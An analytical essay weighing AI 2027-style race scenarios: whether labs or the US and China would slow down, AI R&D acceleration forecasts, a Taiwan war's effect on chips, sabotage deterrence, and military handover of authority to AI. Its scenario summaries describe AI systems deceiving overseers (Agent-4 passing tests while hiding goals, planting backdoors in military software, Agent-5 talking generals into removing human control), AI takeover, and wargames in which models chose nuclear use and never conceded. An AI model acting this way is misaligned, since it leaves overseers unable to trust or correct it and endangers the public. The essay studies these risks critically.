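Developers and governments do sometimes withdraw, delay or restrict an AI system. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o days after releasing it, because the update had made the model excessively flattering. That summer OpenAI postponed an open-weight model to run more safety tests. In April 2026 Anthropic gave only selected organisations access to Mythos Preview because of its hacking ability. Italy's privacy regulator blocked DeepSeek's chatbot in January 2025, though Italy had no leading AI project of its own that the block could set back.

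In all of these cases the developer or the government restricted what the public could use. That is a smaller sacrifice than the one OpenBrain's safety team asks for. OpenAI had an earlier GPT-4o ready to put back, and a developer that keeps a strong model to itself can still use it for research. OpenBrain does the same with Agent-2, withholding it from the public for safety reasons while using it to build Agent-3. The real test would be a company that stops using its best model internally because it doesn't trust the model, even with a rival close behind, and none of these cases shows how that would go.

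Many people inside the companies would apparently like to slow down if others did too. In July 2026 more than 1,200 workers at Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta asked the US government to help build a plan for slowing AI down (Nolan 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*. It makes sense for the workers to ask the government for help if they think no company will stop alone. People in the race that Armstrong and his co-authors describe would do the same.

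### Does Beijing want the same thing?

The committee assumes that China is trying to build superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at everything, and would use it to dominate. But Kyle Chan, a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, told a House committee in April that Chinese policymakers are not aiming for artificial general intelligence, or AI that can do whatever people can (Chan, 2026). On this account, they want AI as a tool and would lose much less by coming second.

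Even the more modest aim is hard to achieve. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) described a shortage of money for putting AI to work across the Chinese economy. Fitting AI to a hospital's procedures, for example, takes months or years of development, and few investors in China will wait that long.

Others think Beijing is in the race. Jacob Helberg, then a member of a congressional commission on China, told Reuters in November 2024 that China was racing toward artificial general intelligence. Mark Beall, a former Pentagon official, also took a race to superintelligence for granted when he testified to Congress, but he argued that nobody can win it and that countries can only survive it (Beall 2025). He wanted the United States to outcompete China commercially and militarily while staying open to narrow talks about superintelligence. In China, Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said in September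 2025 that superintelligence was the ultimate goal.

Chan has the better evidence about the state, since Wu's remark is about one company, whose aims can differ from the government's. But the government's aims could change. According to Kritik Bakis' *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, whether China races or holds back will depend partly on how fast Beijing thinks AI is improving and how hard it would be to catch up. American export controls affect how hard catching up would be. Similarly, in *AI 2027*, China's leader distrusts software companies and prefers manufacturing until hawks in the Communist Party persuade him in mid-2026 to pool the country's AI research. In reality, Moonshot, Zhipu and DeepSeek were still separate companies in late 2026.

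For this first step, though, American beliefs about China matter more than China's actual aims. Chan testified at a House hearing titled "China's Campaign to Steal America's AI Edge". A committee like OpenBrain's would probably have heard far more about Chinese theft than about China's use of AI in hospitals.

### Plan A, or how the step could fail

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project published *AI 2040*, a scenario by most of the team behind *AI 2027* in which this step fails. Under its Plan A, the United States and China agree to hold back superintelligence until 2040. The six authors recommend this plan but don't expect it to happen. They also don't expect whoever leads the race to slow down alone, so they propose removing the reason for racing.

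In the story, superintelligence would have arrived in about 2030, but an American president proposes a joint slowdown in 2029 and China accepts. In the first year, as Hamamoto (2026) summarises it in *What Is AI 2040?*, owners of large data centres declare their chips, each country sends inspectors to the other's sites, and all new training stops. Companies can keep running their existing models. By the end of the year, each government is confident that the other is hiding no more than about 1 per cent of its AI computing.

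Training resumes in 2030, but companies must publish almost all of their research, which lets dozens of others catch up. It stops again in 2035, when AI matches the best human experts, to leave time for alignment research. To discourage cheating, each country builds its new data centres where the other could easily seize them or force their destruction.

In *Introducing Plan A* (2026), Scott Alexander, who wrote parts of the scenario, explains why the team thinks China would agree. Chinese leaders would share Americans' worries about upheaval and loss of control. They would also be losing, and would prefer an enforced tie to defeat. In the original story, too, China is always the side that wants to slow down. In the slowdown ending, it considers going to war if it can't get a mutual slowdown. Diplomats discuss several kinds of deal in December 2027, but neither government wants to appear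 to give in, and they reach no agreement.

It would be harder to get Washington to accept the enforced tie. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, argues that a common danger doesn't settle which country gains the advantage. Access to American algorithms and time to catch up would make a deal attractive to Beijing and, for the same reason, unattractive to Washington. Beijing would see a deal that preserved the American lead as containment.

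Friedman's objection is strong if leaders think that racing is fairly safe, and much weaker if they share the authors' fears. In the two-team example, suppose that under Plan A both sides are completely safe and each is equally likely to build the first superintelligence. The deal is then worth 0.6 to the United States (half of 1 plus half of 0.2), against 0.25 for racing. But a president who expected to win the race and put the risk of disaster at only 30 per cent would value racing at 0.7 and reject the deal. The authors expect events to change leaders' minds by 2029. Friedman replies that Chinese leaders might fully understand the risks and still prefer weaker AI that they control themselves.

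The critical essay *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* points out that the agreement has elaborate rules for how the two countries watch each other's chips but none for deciding which kinds of training are too dangerous. When the countries disagree in the story, their presidents threaten and yell at each other until one gives way. The essay also argues that nuclear deterrence works partly because radar can show whether missiles are in the air. With AI, warnings would come from experts who often disagree, and a government might destroy its rival's data centres by mistake or for some unrelated reason.

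The essay also questions whether China would feel it was losing. The United States is ahead in AI models, but China leads in batteries, drones and industrial robots. One of the plan's authors replied that even a loose agreement would be better than what exists now, and that if China did catch up, the United States would have more reason to want a deal. The second reply is reasonable, but the plan still needs one side to know it is behind and the other to be willing to give up its lead.

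Writers agree less about whether inspections would work. Friedman notes that, by the project's own assessment, important parts of the verification technology are behind schedule or not yet begun. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* is more optimistic, because AI companies already log their experiments and record what employees do on screen, and could let inspectors read the records. That would work for a declared laboratory but wouldn't help inspectors find a secret one.

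Friedman reports that the authors individually put the chance of Plan A happening at 3 to 15 per cent, and estimate a 48 per cent chance that the agreement would collapse or be badly weakened within ten years. According to Hamamoto, all five who gave estimates thought a near-full-speed race was the most likely course, at 25 to 50 per cent. One of them, Lifland, guessed that people would have a 72 per cent chance of avoiding a takeover by misaligned AI under Plan A and a 25 per cent chance in a race.

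Since then the team has become more interested in having the United States act first. Kokotajlo told Rodriguez and Cox that it should regulate its own companies and then invite China to do the same. He argued that Chinese developers learn so much from American models that slowing the Americans would slow China too. In September he told a Senate subcommittee that leading companies use about half of their computing for AI research, and that cutting this to about 10 per cent would slow the race considerably. If Chinese progress depends that much on American progress, OpenBrain's committee overestimated how much a pause would help DeepCent. DeepCent would have kept the AI it had already stolen, but it would have had less to copy afterward.

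### The talks so far

Real diplomacy is far from Plan A. Washington and Beijing agreed in September on a channel for AI incidents, and a November understanding covers human involvement in military AI. These agreements don't limit anyone's training, and neither side has agreed to inspections. They are closer to what Friedman would prefer, which is to start with hotlines, human control over nuclear weapons and limited access to civilian data centres, and build from there.

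An incident channel could still be useful if a company caught its AI sabotaging research, because Washington could warn Beijing to look for the same thing. In the slowdown ending, American diplomats give a warning of this kind in June 2028. They tell China that its newest AI is probably misaligned and offer to prove it if they can examine the weights. The Chinese leaders suspect a trick and refuse, but they agree to run some American-designed tests in their own data centres. The AI passes. By then it may have been in charge of security there for some time.

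## Whether a war would speed AI up or cut off its chips

For a crisis to end in a handover, these stories need a war that either starts after AI is capable enough to take command or spares enough chips to finish developing it. Had China blockaded Taiwan in 2023, no general would have put an AI in command, because even the best models at the time could not reliably book a flight. A war that destroyed the chip factories could also keep AI from ever becoming capable enough, or delay it for years.

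### How close AI is

In the race ending of *AI 2027*, AI passes four milestones in nine months.

| Milestone | What the AI can do | Date in the story |
|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | The programming of the best engineer at an AI company, but faster and cheaply enough to run many copies | March 2027 |
| Superhuman AI researcher | The same for every intellectual task in AI research | August 2027 |
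| Superintelligent AI researcher | AI research, vastly better than the best human | November 2027 |
| Artificial superintelligence | Every intellectual task, much better than the best human | December 2027 |

Only the last milestone would be much help to a general who wants to hand over decisions. A superhuman coder can break into networks but may know little about moving an army. In the summer of 2027, OpenBrain's executives start asking Agent-3 for strategic advice, but the advice is less useful because Agent-3 tends to tell people what they want to hear. The generals give up control in 2028, after the last milestone. If fighting had broken out in February 2027, when both countries were moving forces around Taiwan, no AI would have been fit to take over from the generals.

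Real progress was slower at first. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, published in February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) compared the story's numerical predictions for 2025 with what had happened and put progress at about 65 per cent of the predicted pace. For example, they had expected a score of 85 per cent by mid-2025 on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing faults in real software, but the best model scored 74.5. OpenAI's revenue grew slightly faster than they had predicted. By July, with more data, they had raised their estimate of the overall pace to about 75 per cent.

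The story came out 21 months before the start of 2027, and its takeoff lasts that whole year. At 65 per cent of the story's pace, those 21 months become 32, and the takeoff runs from late 2027 to mid-2029. At 75 per cent, it runs from about August 2027 to late 2028. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo expected the takeoff later than their simple calculation implied, between mid-2028 and mid-2030, because they thought companies could not keep adding computing power and staff so quickly.

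In November they changed their minds, after METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, spent 11 weeks studying how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, and that METR tentatively attributed 80 per cent of the speed-up to AI. From this, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI was making Anthropic's progress 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be, which is five months ahead of *AI 2027*. This doesn't contradict the earlier figure of 75 per cent, which averages many kinds of measurement, because the new figure covers only AI's help with AI research.

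The result surprised them. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive model had put the chance of a speed-up this large by November below 4 per cent. They now all expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down, and they see a 35 to 65 per cent chance that before 2028 somebody will build an AI able to automate all white-collar work. The second forecast matters more for a handover, because such an AI could do the work of a staff officer or a factory manager.

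### Reasons to doubt the new dates

METR's estimate is less certain than the headline figure suggests. The acceleration ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analysed the tests, and it fell to 1.4 when METR included other companies' models. Outsiders also can't check much of the reasoning. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help competitors.

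In *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) largely endorsed METR's findings before having second thoughts. One concerns the chips that researchers use for experiments. METR ruled out faster growth in computing power for training as the main cause of the acceleration, but didn't rule out the same for experiments. A company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to give them more chips, so hardware may have caused some of the acceleration that METR attributes to AI.

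Tadepalli also distrusts Anthropic staff's estimates of their own speed. In informal polls, they reported that AI made them up to 12 times as fast. Even a sevenfold gain would imply that Anthropic should rather lose 98 per cent of its researchers than its best models, and Tadepalli doubts that many researchers there would agree. OpenAI asked its own researchers a similar question. The median answer was that they would give up 40 per cent of their team's staff, or 30 per cent of its computing power, to use the latest models instead of GPT-5.2. Tadepalli calculates from this that the latest models make researchers about 1.3 times as fast and overall progress only 10 to 12 per cent faster. The comparison leaves out the considerable help that GPT-5.2 already provided, and Tadepalli agrees that the true figure for AI's contribution is probably higher.

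Google DeepMind is a second reason for doubt. Tadepalli points out that its results on automating research look more like OpenAI's than like METR's account of Anthropic. Yet DeepMind's public models caught up with its competitors' in the autumn, which would be odd if progress now depended mainly on having the best AI to do the research. But Koray Kavukcuoglu, a senior leader at DeepMind, said that AI that helps build its successors was a major factor in the company's recent gains, in an interview that The News International reported at the end of November.

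Naam (2026) argues in *Where's the “intelligence explosion”?* that AI's contribution to its own improvement would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to be self-sustaining. Roughly, a 10 per cent improvement in AI leads to a further improvement of only 1 or 2 per cent, then a fraction of a per cent, and the process dies out unless people keep adding chips and staff. Naam wrote this in September, before METR's study provided some evidence of a stronger effect. METR found no obvious barrier to further acceleration over the next year, but the process could speed up for a year and still die out later.

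Another of Tadepalli's points is the best reason for caution about a handover. METR studied progress toward automating AI research, mostly on tasks with clear answers, but most of a general's decisions and many of a manager's have no clear answers. An AI could become a superhuman researcher and then spend years learning to run a wartime supply chain, because nobody has good data on what the right decisions would have been. Lifland and his co-authors assume that superhuman researchers would solve this problem quickly, which is possible, but METR's study is not evidence for it.

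Opinions on timing still differ widely. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50 per cent, but would be surprised not to see something close to one by the end of 2028 if nobody slows down. Dates from late 2027 to about 2030 are all plausible for the stories, and a long delay between automated research and AI fit for command would push those dates into the 2030s.

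### How much depends on Taiwan

In *AI 2027*, TSMC makes more than 80 per cent of American AI chips in Taiwan for Nvidia and other designers. The real dependence on Taiwan may be greater. According to Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, virtually all of the chips behind the leading models are made there.

The United States has started to make some of its own AI chips. In October 2025, Nvidia and TSMC presented the first American-made wafer of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, from TSMC's plant in Arizona. At that time, the wafers still had to go to Taiwan for advanced packaging, which joins the processor to its memory, so a blockade would have stopped these chips too. TSMC has said that about 30 per cent of its most advanced capacity will be in Arizona once it finishes all the plants planned there. In a trade agreement of January 2026, Taiwanese companies promised to invest $250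 billion in American chip and AI industries, and their government offered another $250 billion in credit, according to the Stimson Center's *All-In on AI*. But a chip factory takes years to build, so this money will add little to supply in 2027.

The essay *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* says a war would almost certainly slow AI down. It cites two estimates of how long it would take to recover from the loss of Taiwan's factories, but doesn't choose between them. One is that other firms would need 20 months to catch up with TSMC. The other is that world production of microprocessors would fall to the level of the early 2000s for perhaps 15 years.

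### What a blockade would leave running

A blockade stops deliveries of new chips, but companies can keep using the ones they already have. Epoch AI estimated in January 2026 that the world's installed computing power for AI had been growing about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. Suppose the United States has 100 units of computing power when a blockade begins. Without the blockade, growth at the world rate would bring that to 330 units a year later. If the blockade stops every delivery for that year, the country will still have about 100 units, minus a few chips that fail. If deliveries then resume and growth returns to the old rate, it will reach 330 units a year late.

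If the chip factories are destroyed, the loss is much greater. After 20 months without new chips, the United States would have 100 units of computing power instead of about 730, though that is still roughly what it had on the first day of the war.

Whether 100 units are enough depends on what AI can already do. In the story, OpenBrain runs 250,000 copies of Agent-3 in June 2027, using only 6 per cent of its computing power. A blockade that started that month would leave all of them working, and they would still discover better algorithms, which *AI 2027* treats as the source of about half of AI progress in normal times. But their research would be slower, because testing algorithms also takes chips. Even without a blockade, OpenBrain's 300,000 copies of Agent-4 spend much of their time waiting for experiments.

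A government could also give one company other companies' chips, which is how OpenBrain's share of the world's computing power rises from 20 to 50 per cent in the slowdown ending. At the growth rate above, multiplying computing power by 2.5 takes about nine months, so for OpenBrain the transfer would make up for most of a year's blockade. It would hurt the rest of the American economy, because hospitals, banks and software companies would lose the AI services they had come to rely on.

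### War as a brake

A world war would interrupt the supply of chips, and it could also reduce investment in AI. *AI 2027 versus World War 2027*, a forum post about a war over Taiwan that merges with the wars over Ukraine and Iran, asks whether economic warfare could burst America's AI bubble while China's industry kept advancing. Data centres cost hundreds of billions of dollars, and the investors who pay for them expect customers. In a severe recession, companies might cancel new data centres even if they could get the chips.

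A commenter on the post doubts that China would escape the damage. China makes a large share of the world's goods and the United States buys many of them, so ending trade between them could hold AI back in both countries. The two might also attack each other's power grids, including with electromagnetic pulse weapons, which destroy electronics, or fight a large-scale cyberwar. These attacks would be worse for AI than a blockade because they affect chips already installed, and a data centre without electricity contributes nothing to the 100 units in the example above.

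The reply is that governments at war would put whatever still worked to military use. According to *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines*, leaders who came to see AI as decisive during a war might start secret crash programmes, with little room for safety research. They might also attack each other's chip plants and data centres, though enough sabotage could delay AI significantly.

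A war might slow AI research as a whole while leading armies to adopt existing AI much faster than in peacetime. If war came before AI could do an officer's job, the slowdown would matter more, because armies would lack an AI worth adopting. If war came afterwards, a shortage of new chips would do little to prevent a handover. Governments would already have the AI, the chips to run it and a strong reason to use both, although commanders might still refuse to give up control.

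A war could also change who is ahead. Another commenter on the forum post suggests that China could end up with about as much computing power as the United States by cutting off Taiwan. Neither OpenBrain nor DeepCent would then have a lead to give up if it found its AI was misaligned. Similarly, in the race model of Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, two teams that know they are level take no safety precautions.

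But it isn't clear that China would catch up. The AI Futures Project argues in *why america wins* that China stays behind in its story because it has less computing power, while the United States can rely on TSMC for chips. Losing TSMC would remove the main American advantage if China didn't rely on foreign chips too. *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* points out that in a war the United States would almost certainly stop selling chips to China and crack down on smuggling. The United States would also keep its larger initial stock of chips, its plants in Arizona and those of the American chipmaker Intel. China's own factories would probably suffer less disruption than Taiwan's, but they make less competitive chips. The balance would depend on which country expanded production faster, and the post calls for proper modeling of that question.

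China might do better by threatening Taiwan than by invading it. A blockade, or the capture of some outlying islands, could give Beijing something to trade for looser export controls or access to TSMC's technology. The crisis would then end with more chips in China and the chip factories intact, and the AI race could continue with a smaller gap between the two sides.

### Sabotage as a deterrent

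Some strategists think the threat of sabotage could stop the race before it reaches superintelligence. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. If one state seemed close to an AI that would let it dominate the others, its rivals would disable the project. They could start with spying and covert sabotage, then move to open cyberattacks and finally bomb the data centres. Since every state would know this, none would try for a decisive lead. The paper recommends making the steps of escalation clear in advance and building data centres far from cities, so that an attack on one wouldn't look like an attack on the population.

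Under this proposal, fear of a rival makes a handover less likely, because the threat of being bombed gives a government a reason to hold back. A treaty backed by inspectors could do the same. Deterrence by sabotage doesn't require a treaty, but it does require governments to recognise a dangerous project in time and be able to stop it.

A rival's AI project may be difficult to stop. In *AI 2027*, American cyberattacks on DeepCent do little damage because China has already moved 40 per cent of its AI computing power to a site with no outside connections. Bombing would destroy chips but not necessarily the AI. Agent-2's weights in the story take up about 3 terabytes, which would fit on a single large hard drive, so a company could keep copies in several places and restart wherever it had enough chips. An attack is most effective when the project needs most of a country's chips and can't be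 moved elsewhere.

Something like the physical part of the proposal has already happened. Much as in the 2026 scenario, Iranian drones damaged two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates in March 2026, early in the war over Iran. They also damaged facilities in Bahrain, according to Geo News' *Amazon says unable to reactivate UAE, Bahrain data centres* (2026). Six months later, Amazon's cloud business announced that it could not restore the data in one of its three Emirati zones. Its Bahrain region was effectively offline, Haranas (2026) reports in *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes*. Iran said in July that it had destroyed Amazon's main data hub in Bahrain with cruise missiles, but TechSpot's *Iran claims it destroyed Amazon's main data hub in Bahrain* (2026) attributes the claim to Iran's own forces.

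If a country with far fewer weapons than China can put data centres out of action for half a year, a great power probably can too. But the strikes didn't show that sabotage can stop an AI project. The Amazon sites were within easy range of Iran and served cloud customers in the Gulf, and METR found that Anthropic's research was speeding up later the same year. China would have to hit many large sites on the American mainland to sabotage American AI in the way Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang have in mind, and an American president might take such an attack for the start of a nuclear war.

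The threat could also cause the kind of crisis the stories describe. A government that expects an attack on its data centres has reason to defend them with systems that react very fast, and to finish its AI before the attack. Deterrence of this kind works best if both sides are sure that neither is close to winning, and *AI 2027* assumes that by August 2027 they won't be sure of this.

### When a war over Taiwan is likely

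American officials think a Chinese invasion of Taiwan before 2028 is increasingly unlikely, even though Xi Jinping told his armed forces to be ready to take the island by 2027, according to The Straits Times' *US sees Chinese invasion of Taiwan unlikely in 2027 despite 2027 timeline* (2026). An anti-corruption campaign has set back China's preparations and left its seven-member military commission with only two active members, including Xi. Beijing also wants to see who wins Taiwan's presidential election in January 2028, since a friendlier government might make force unnecessary. The officials think the danger will grow if the ruling Democratic Progressive Party wins again, especially if President Lai Ching-te stays in office.

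The American armed forces are still preparing for 2027. General Ronald Clark, who commands the US Army in the Pacific, says the year is a deadline for readiness, not a prediction of war (*Could China Invade Taiwan In 2027?*, 2026). In *The Taiwan Strait is not on the verge of war*, Liu (2026) goes further and argues that talk of 2027 exaggerates the danger and causes needless panic.

Numerical forecasts are harder to find. *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* cites the prediction market Manifold, where users at the time put the chance of an invasion at about 22 per cent by the end of 2027 and 37 per cent before 2030. The paper calls the first figure a bit high, and officials' later statements suggest the same. Neither figure seems to include a blockade. Other markets gave higher chances of a more limited conflict, and even a partial blockade could interrupt the supply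 of chips.

If Lifland and his co-authors are right, the dangerous period around Taiwan could begin just as AI becomes able to do an officer's job, and a war in 2028 would then come at about the worst time. If Tadepalli is right, a war that year would come too early for a handover and would mainly delay AI.

The two dates may also affect each other. The officials explain China's calculations by elections and military readiness, without mentioning AI. If Chinese leaders came to fear American superintelligence, the best time to cut off the chips would be before the Americans had it. *An “Optimistic” 2027 Timeline*, an alternative to the *AI 2027* story, has China invade in late 2026 because old and smuggled chips aren't enough to keep up with OpenBrain. Such a war would make a rapid handover less likely because AI couldn't yet run an army. In *AI 2027*, hawks in Beijing don't urgently press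 for action against Taiwan until August 2027, four months before superintelligence. By then, OpenBrain already has most of the chips it needs.

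## Whether commanders would hand authority to AI in a crisis

Even if AI were capable of taking command when a crisis came, generals, ministers or a president would still have to give it authority that they had always kept. The armed forces in these stories give up quite different kinds of authority, although the stories make the handover look like a single step.

### How commanders give way in the stories

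In *AI 2027*, the president wonders in August 2027 whether it is completely safe to connect OpenBrain's AIs to military command networks, and the company assures him that the AIs are fully obedient. By mid-2028 Agent-5 still formally needs permission for high-level decisions, but the authorities almost always accept its recommendations.

Agent-5 warns the generals about China's new weapons and promises them weapons that can resist whatever China produces within a few months. The generals accept taking humans out of the loop and speed up Agent-5's spread through the armed forces and the arms industry.

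The story doesn't specify which decisions people stop making, and nobody in it gives Agent-5 the nuclear codes or signs an order putting it in command. The authors think their plot would work even if Agent-5 were no better at politics than a typical corporate lobbyist. This is plausible only because officials already trust Agent-5 and the AIs that should be checking it are either obsolete or on its side. A human lobbyist who described secret Chinese weapons to the Pentagon would have to convince analysts who have their own satellites and spies.

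In the 2026 scenario *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?*, Agent-4 tells foreign leaders that they will be able to see everything it does and can shut it down if it stops acting in the national interest. A few weeks later, it is aiming their drones and missiles. Shutting it down is then much harder, because a government that does so during the crisis also loses its targeting system.

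Governments that refuse aren't safe either, since Agent-4 hides backdoors in their military software. But neither Agent-4 nor its Chinese ally manages to break into any country's nuclear command system. The scenario also has an AI adviser that makes war less likely. After the Iranian drone strike, American leaders are tempted to ignore foreign threats and carry on, but their AI, Elara-3, persuades them to make a deal.

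### Three decisions under one name

"Taking humans out of the loop" could mean letting software fire at incoming missiles. It could also mean that a president stays formally in charge but relies on an AI to judge whether an attack is coming and how to respond. Or it could mean giving an AI standing command of a force, so that it chooses targets and times its attacks without waiting for orders.

The best argument for letting a defense system fire automatically is speed. An officer who must approve every shot against forty missiles has no time to judge any of them. The officer also has little to add, because commanders can decide in advance what counts as a target and engineers can test the system on thousands of simulated attacks.

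This argument is much weaker for advice on strategy. A missile's speed limits the time available to shoot it down, but nothing comparable limits the time for deciding whether to invade an island or accept a ceasefire. An AI can write a plan in seconds, but a president can't understand it any faster than before. Slovic and Lin warn in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war* (2026) that today's AI could overwhelm leaders with information in a crisis and worsen the blind spots in their thinking. Strategic advice is also harder to test, because no two states have ever fought a nuclear war, so there is no record of which advice works.

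The pressure to hand authority to AI is strong in nuclear retaliation, because a missile can cross the Pacific in about half an hour. But a country doesn't have to respond in that time if its submarines would survive the attack. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* argues that nuclear states are less likely to adopt AI in ways that raise the risk of machine-speed escalation if they are confident they could strike back. A government worried about a fast enemy might therefore do better to buy submarines than to automate its decisions.

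Speed is a stronger reason to give an AI standing command once a war has begun, because an army whose orders take an hour is at a serious disadvantage against one whose orders take a minute. That supports automating moves within a battle, but it doesn't follow that an AI should decide whether the war widens or stops, since a delay in that decision can give both sides time to reconsider.

Keeping AI out of nuclear decisions may be difficult in practice. Hirsh (2025) reports in *The AI Doomsday Machine Is Closer to Reality Than You Think* that experts on AI and nuclear weapons are troubled that decisions about nuclear and conventional weapons are getting harder to separate. For example, an AI that aims conventional missiles might destroy a radar that the enemy also uses to watch for nuclear attack, and so make a nuclear decision that nobody meant to delegate to it.

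### Retaliation on a machine's word

Critch's Flash War story, in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, has two versions, and both end in annihilation. In version 1a, machines retaliate by themselves, while in 1b, officers follow their government's public instruction to retaliate with everything they have if the system reports an attack.

The officers in 1b have no more freedom than the machine, so the result is the same. Each government announces in advance what its officers will do, because it wants the enemy to believe its threat. Suppose each country's system has a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm every year. If every alarm leads to retaliation, the two countries have a 36 per cent chance of avoiding war for ten years. That chance is the same with officers who always obey, but it rises to about 90 per cent if officers recognise nine false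 alarms in ten and don't retaliate.

In September 1983, satellites reported five American missiles heading for the Soviet Union. The Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov judged the report a malfunction, partly because a real first strike would have involved far more missiles and partly because ground radar didn't confirm it. An officer who received satellite data, radar data and intelligence summaries through a single AI might have had nothing to compare the warning with.

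AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* argues that no government is likely to delegate nuclear launch to machines, now or in the future. It also argues that arms racing, miscalculation and machine speed could already be making people more likely to start a war. If that is right, version 1b is the one to worry about. Critch says a slow war gives people more chances to make peace than a flash war does, though armies of autonomous robots could also kill everyone slowly.

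### Whether people follow a machine's advice

The danger of 1b depends on how readily officers trust a machine. Researchers call it *automation bias* when people rely on a machine more than its accuracy justifies, and *algorithm aversion* when they ignore it though it is probably right.

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Each person saw ten pictures of partly hidden aircraft and had 7 or 10 seconds per picture to decide whether the aircraft belonged to their own country or an enemy. In most rounds, an AI or a human analyst then suggested an answer, which was right or wrong at random, and the person could change theirs. The instructions described the adviser as either extensively tested or still in testing.

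People changed 23 per cent of their answers. When the adviser was an AI, the estimated rate was 20 per cent for people with the least background in AI, rose to a peak of 25 per cent for people with more, and fell to 16 per cent for those with the most. A little knowledge seems to make people more willing to follow an AI, though the differences are modest. Participants also had good reason to take advice, because they got only 2.65 of the 5 practice pictures right on average, hardly better than guessing.

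In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, in May 2025. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier study who were 25 or younger and had attended university. In the easier rounds, when the AI was wrong, cadets switched to its answer about 8 per cent of the time, compared with 18 per cent for the other group. The cadets were better at recognising aircraft (77 per cent right in practice, against 52 per cent), but the switching estimates allow for this difference.

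The study also reports that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45 per cent of trials. This probably exaggerates their distrust, because advice counted as followed only if someone switched to it. A cadet who was right from the start and kept the answer seems to count as rejecting the advice.

Cadets switched nearly twice as often when the instructions described the adviser as extensively tested. Relying on test results is sensible with ordinary software, but it wouldn't protect them from an AI like Agent-4, which does very well on tests while hiding its goals. Kahn and colleagues also point out that things can go wrong even without automation bias if soldiers follow standing procedures that put too much trust in an algorithm. The officers in Flash War 1b work under such a procedure.

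Real accidents have involved both crews who relied on automation and crews who disregarded it. Horowitz and Kahn cite two in 2003 in which the Patriot air-defence system's automatic tracking and identification failed, contributing to three deaths. The crews normally favoured the automatic settings. Kahn and colleagues cite the USS Vincennes, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 after its crew rejected the computer's correct identification of the plane as civilian.

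Even commanders who aren't biased can come to depend on an AI because it replaces their staff. Using the Maven Smart System, which finds and identifies targets with AI, 20 people in a US Army corps performed about as well as a targeting cell of more than 2,000 in the Iraq war. In the 2026 war against Iran, the American command reportedly used Maven to give senior officers information in minutes rather than hours or days. An officer may still approve each strike, but 20 people can't check by hand what 2,000 used to produce, and the army couldn't quickly replace the missing staff if it had to switch Maven off.

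### People and models in crisis games

Commanders who rely on AI for advice also need to know what it will recommend under pressure. *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) compared national security experts with GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Those models are now outdated, but the results for the experts are still useful.

In the game, 214 experts in 48 teams advised the American president during a crisis set in 2026, in which many small Chinese militia vessels faced an American carrier group near the Taiwan Strait. The teams first recommended rules for using a new AI weapon. The researchers varied how accurate the weapon was and how well its crew was trained. In the second half, the president had used the weapon regardless of the team's advice, and it had killed Chinese militiamen by mistake. The teams then chose a response.

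Neither the weapon's accuracy nor the crew's training had a statistically significant effect on what the experts chose, though with only 48 teams the study could have missed a modest effect. Still, both ought to matter a great deal to anyone deciding how much authority to give a weapon. The models chose between 9 and 16 of the 21 possible actions about as often as the experts did. GPT-3.5 was closest to the experts overall, but it chose to fire on Chinese vessels and to let the AI weapon work fully automatically more often than the other two models did. None of the models played differently when the researchers described the imaginary advisers as strict pacifists or aggressive sociopaths.

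*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) used newer models, although stronger ones have since come out. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. On each turn, both sides chose at the same time from 30 options, ranging from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. They also announced their intentions, but didn't have to follow through. The program occasionally replaced a choice with a more violent one to simulate an accident.

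| Model | Used battlefield nuclear weapons | Threatened all-out nuclear attack or went further | Reached all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% of games | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

Both of GPT-5.2's all-out wars came from the accident rule, which pushed already extreme choices to the maximum. Gemini chose its one all-out war deliberately. No model ever chose any of the eight options for making concessions, even when it was losing. After one side used nuclear weapons, the other de-escalated only 25 per cent of the time, according to Axios' *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026).

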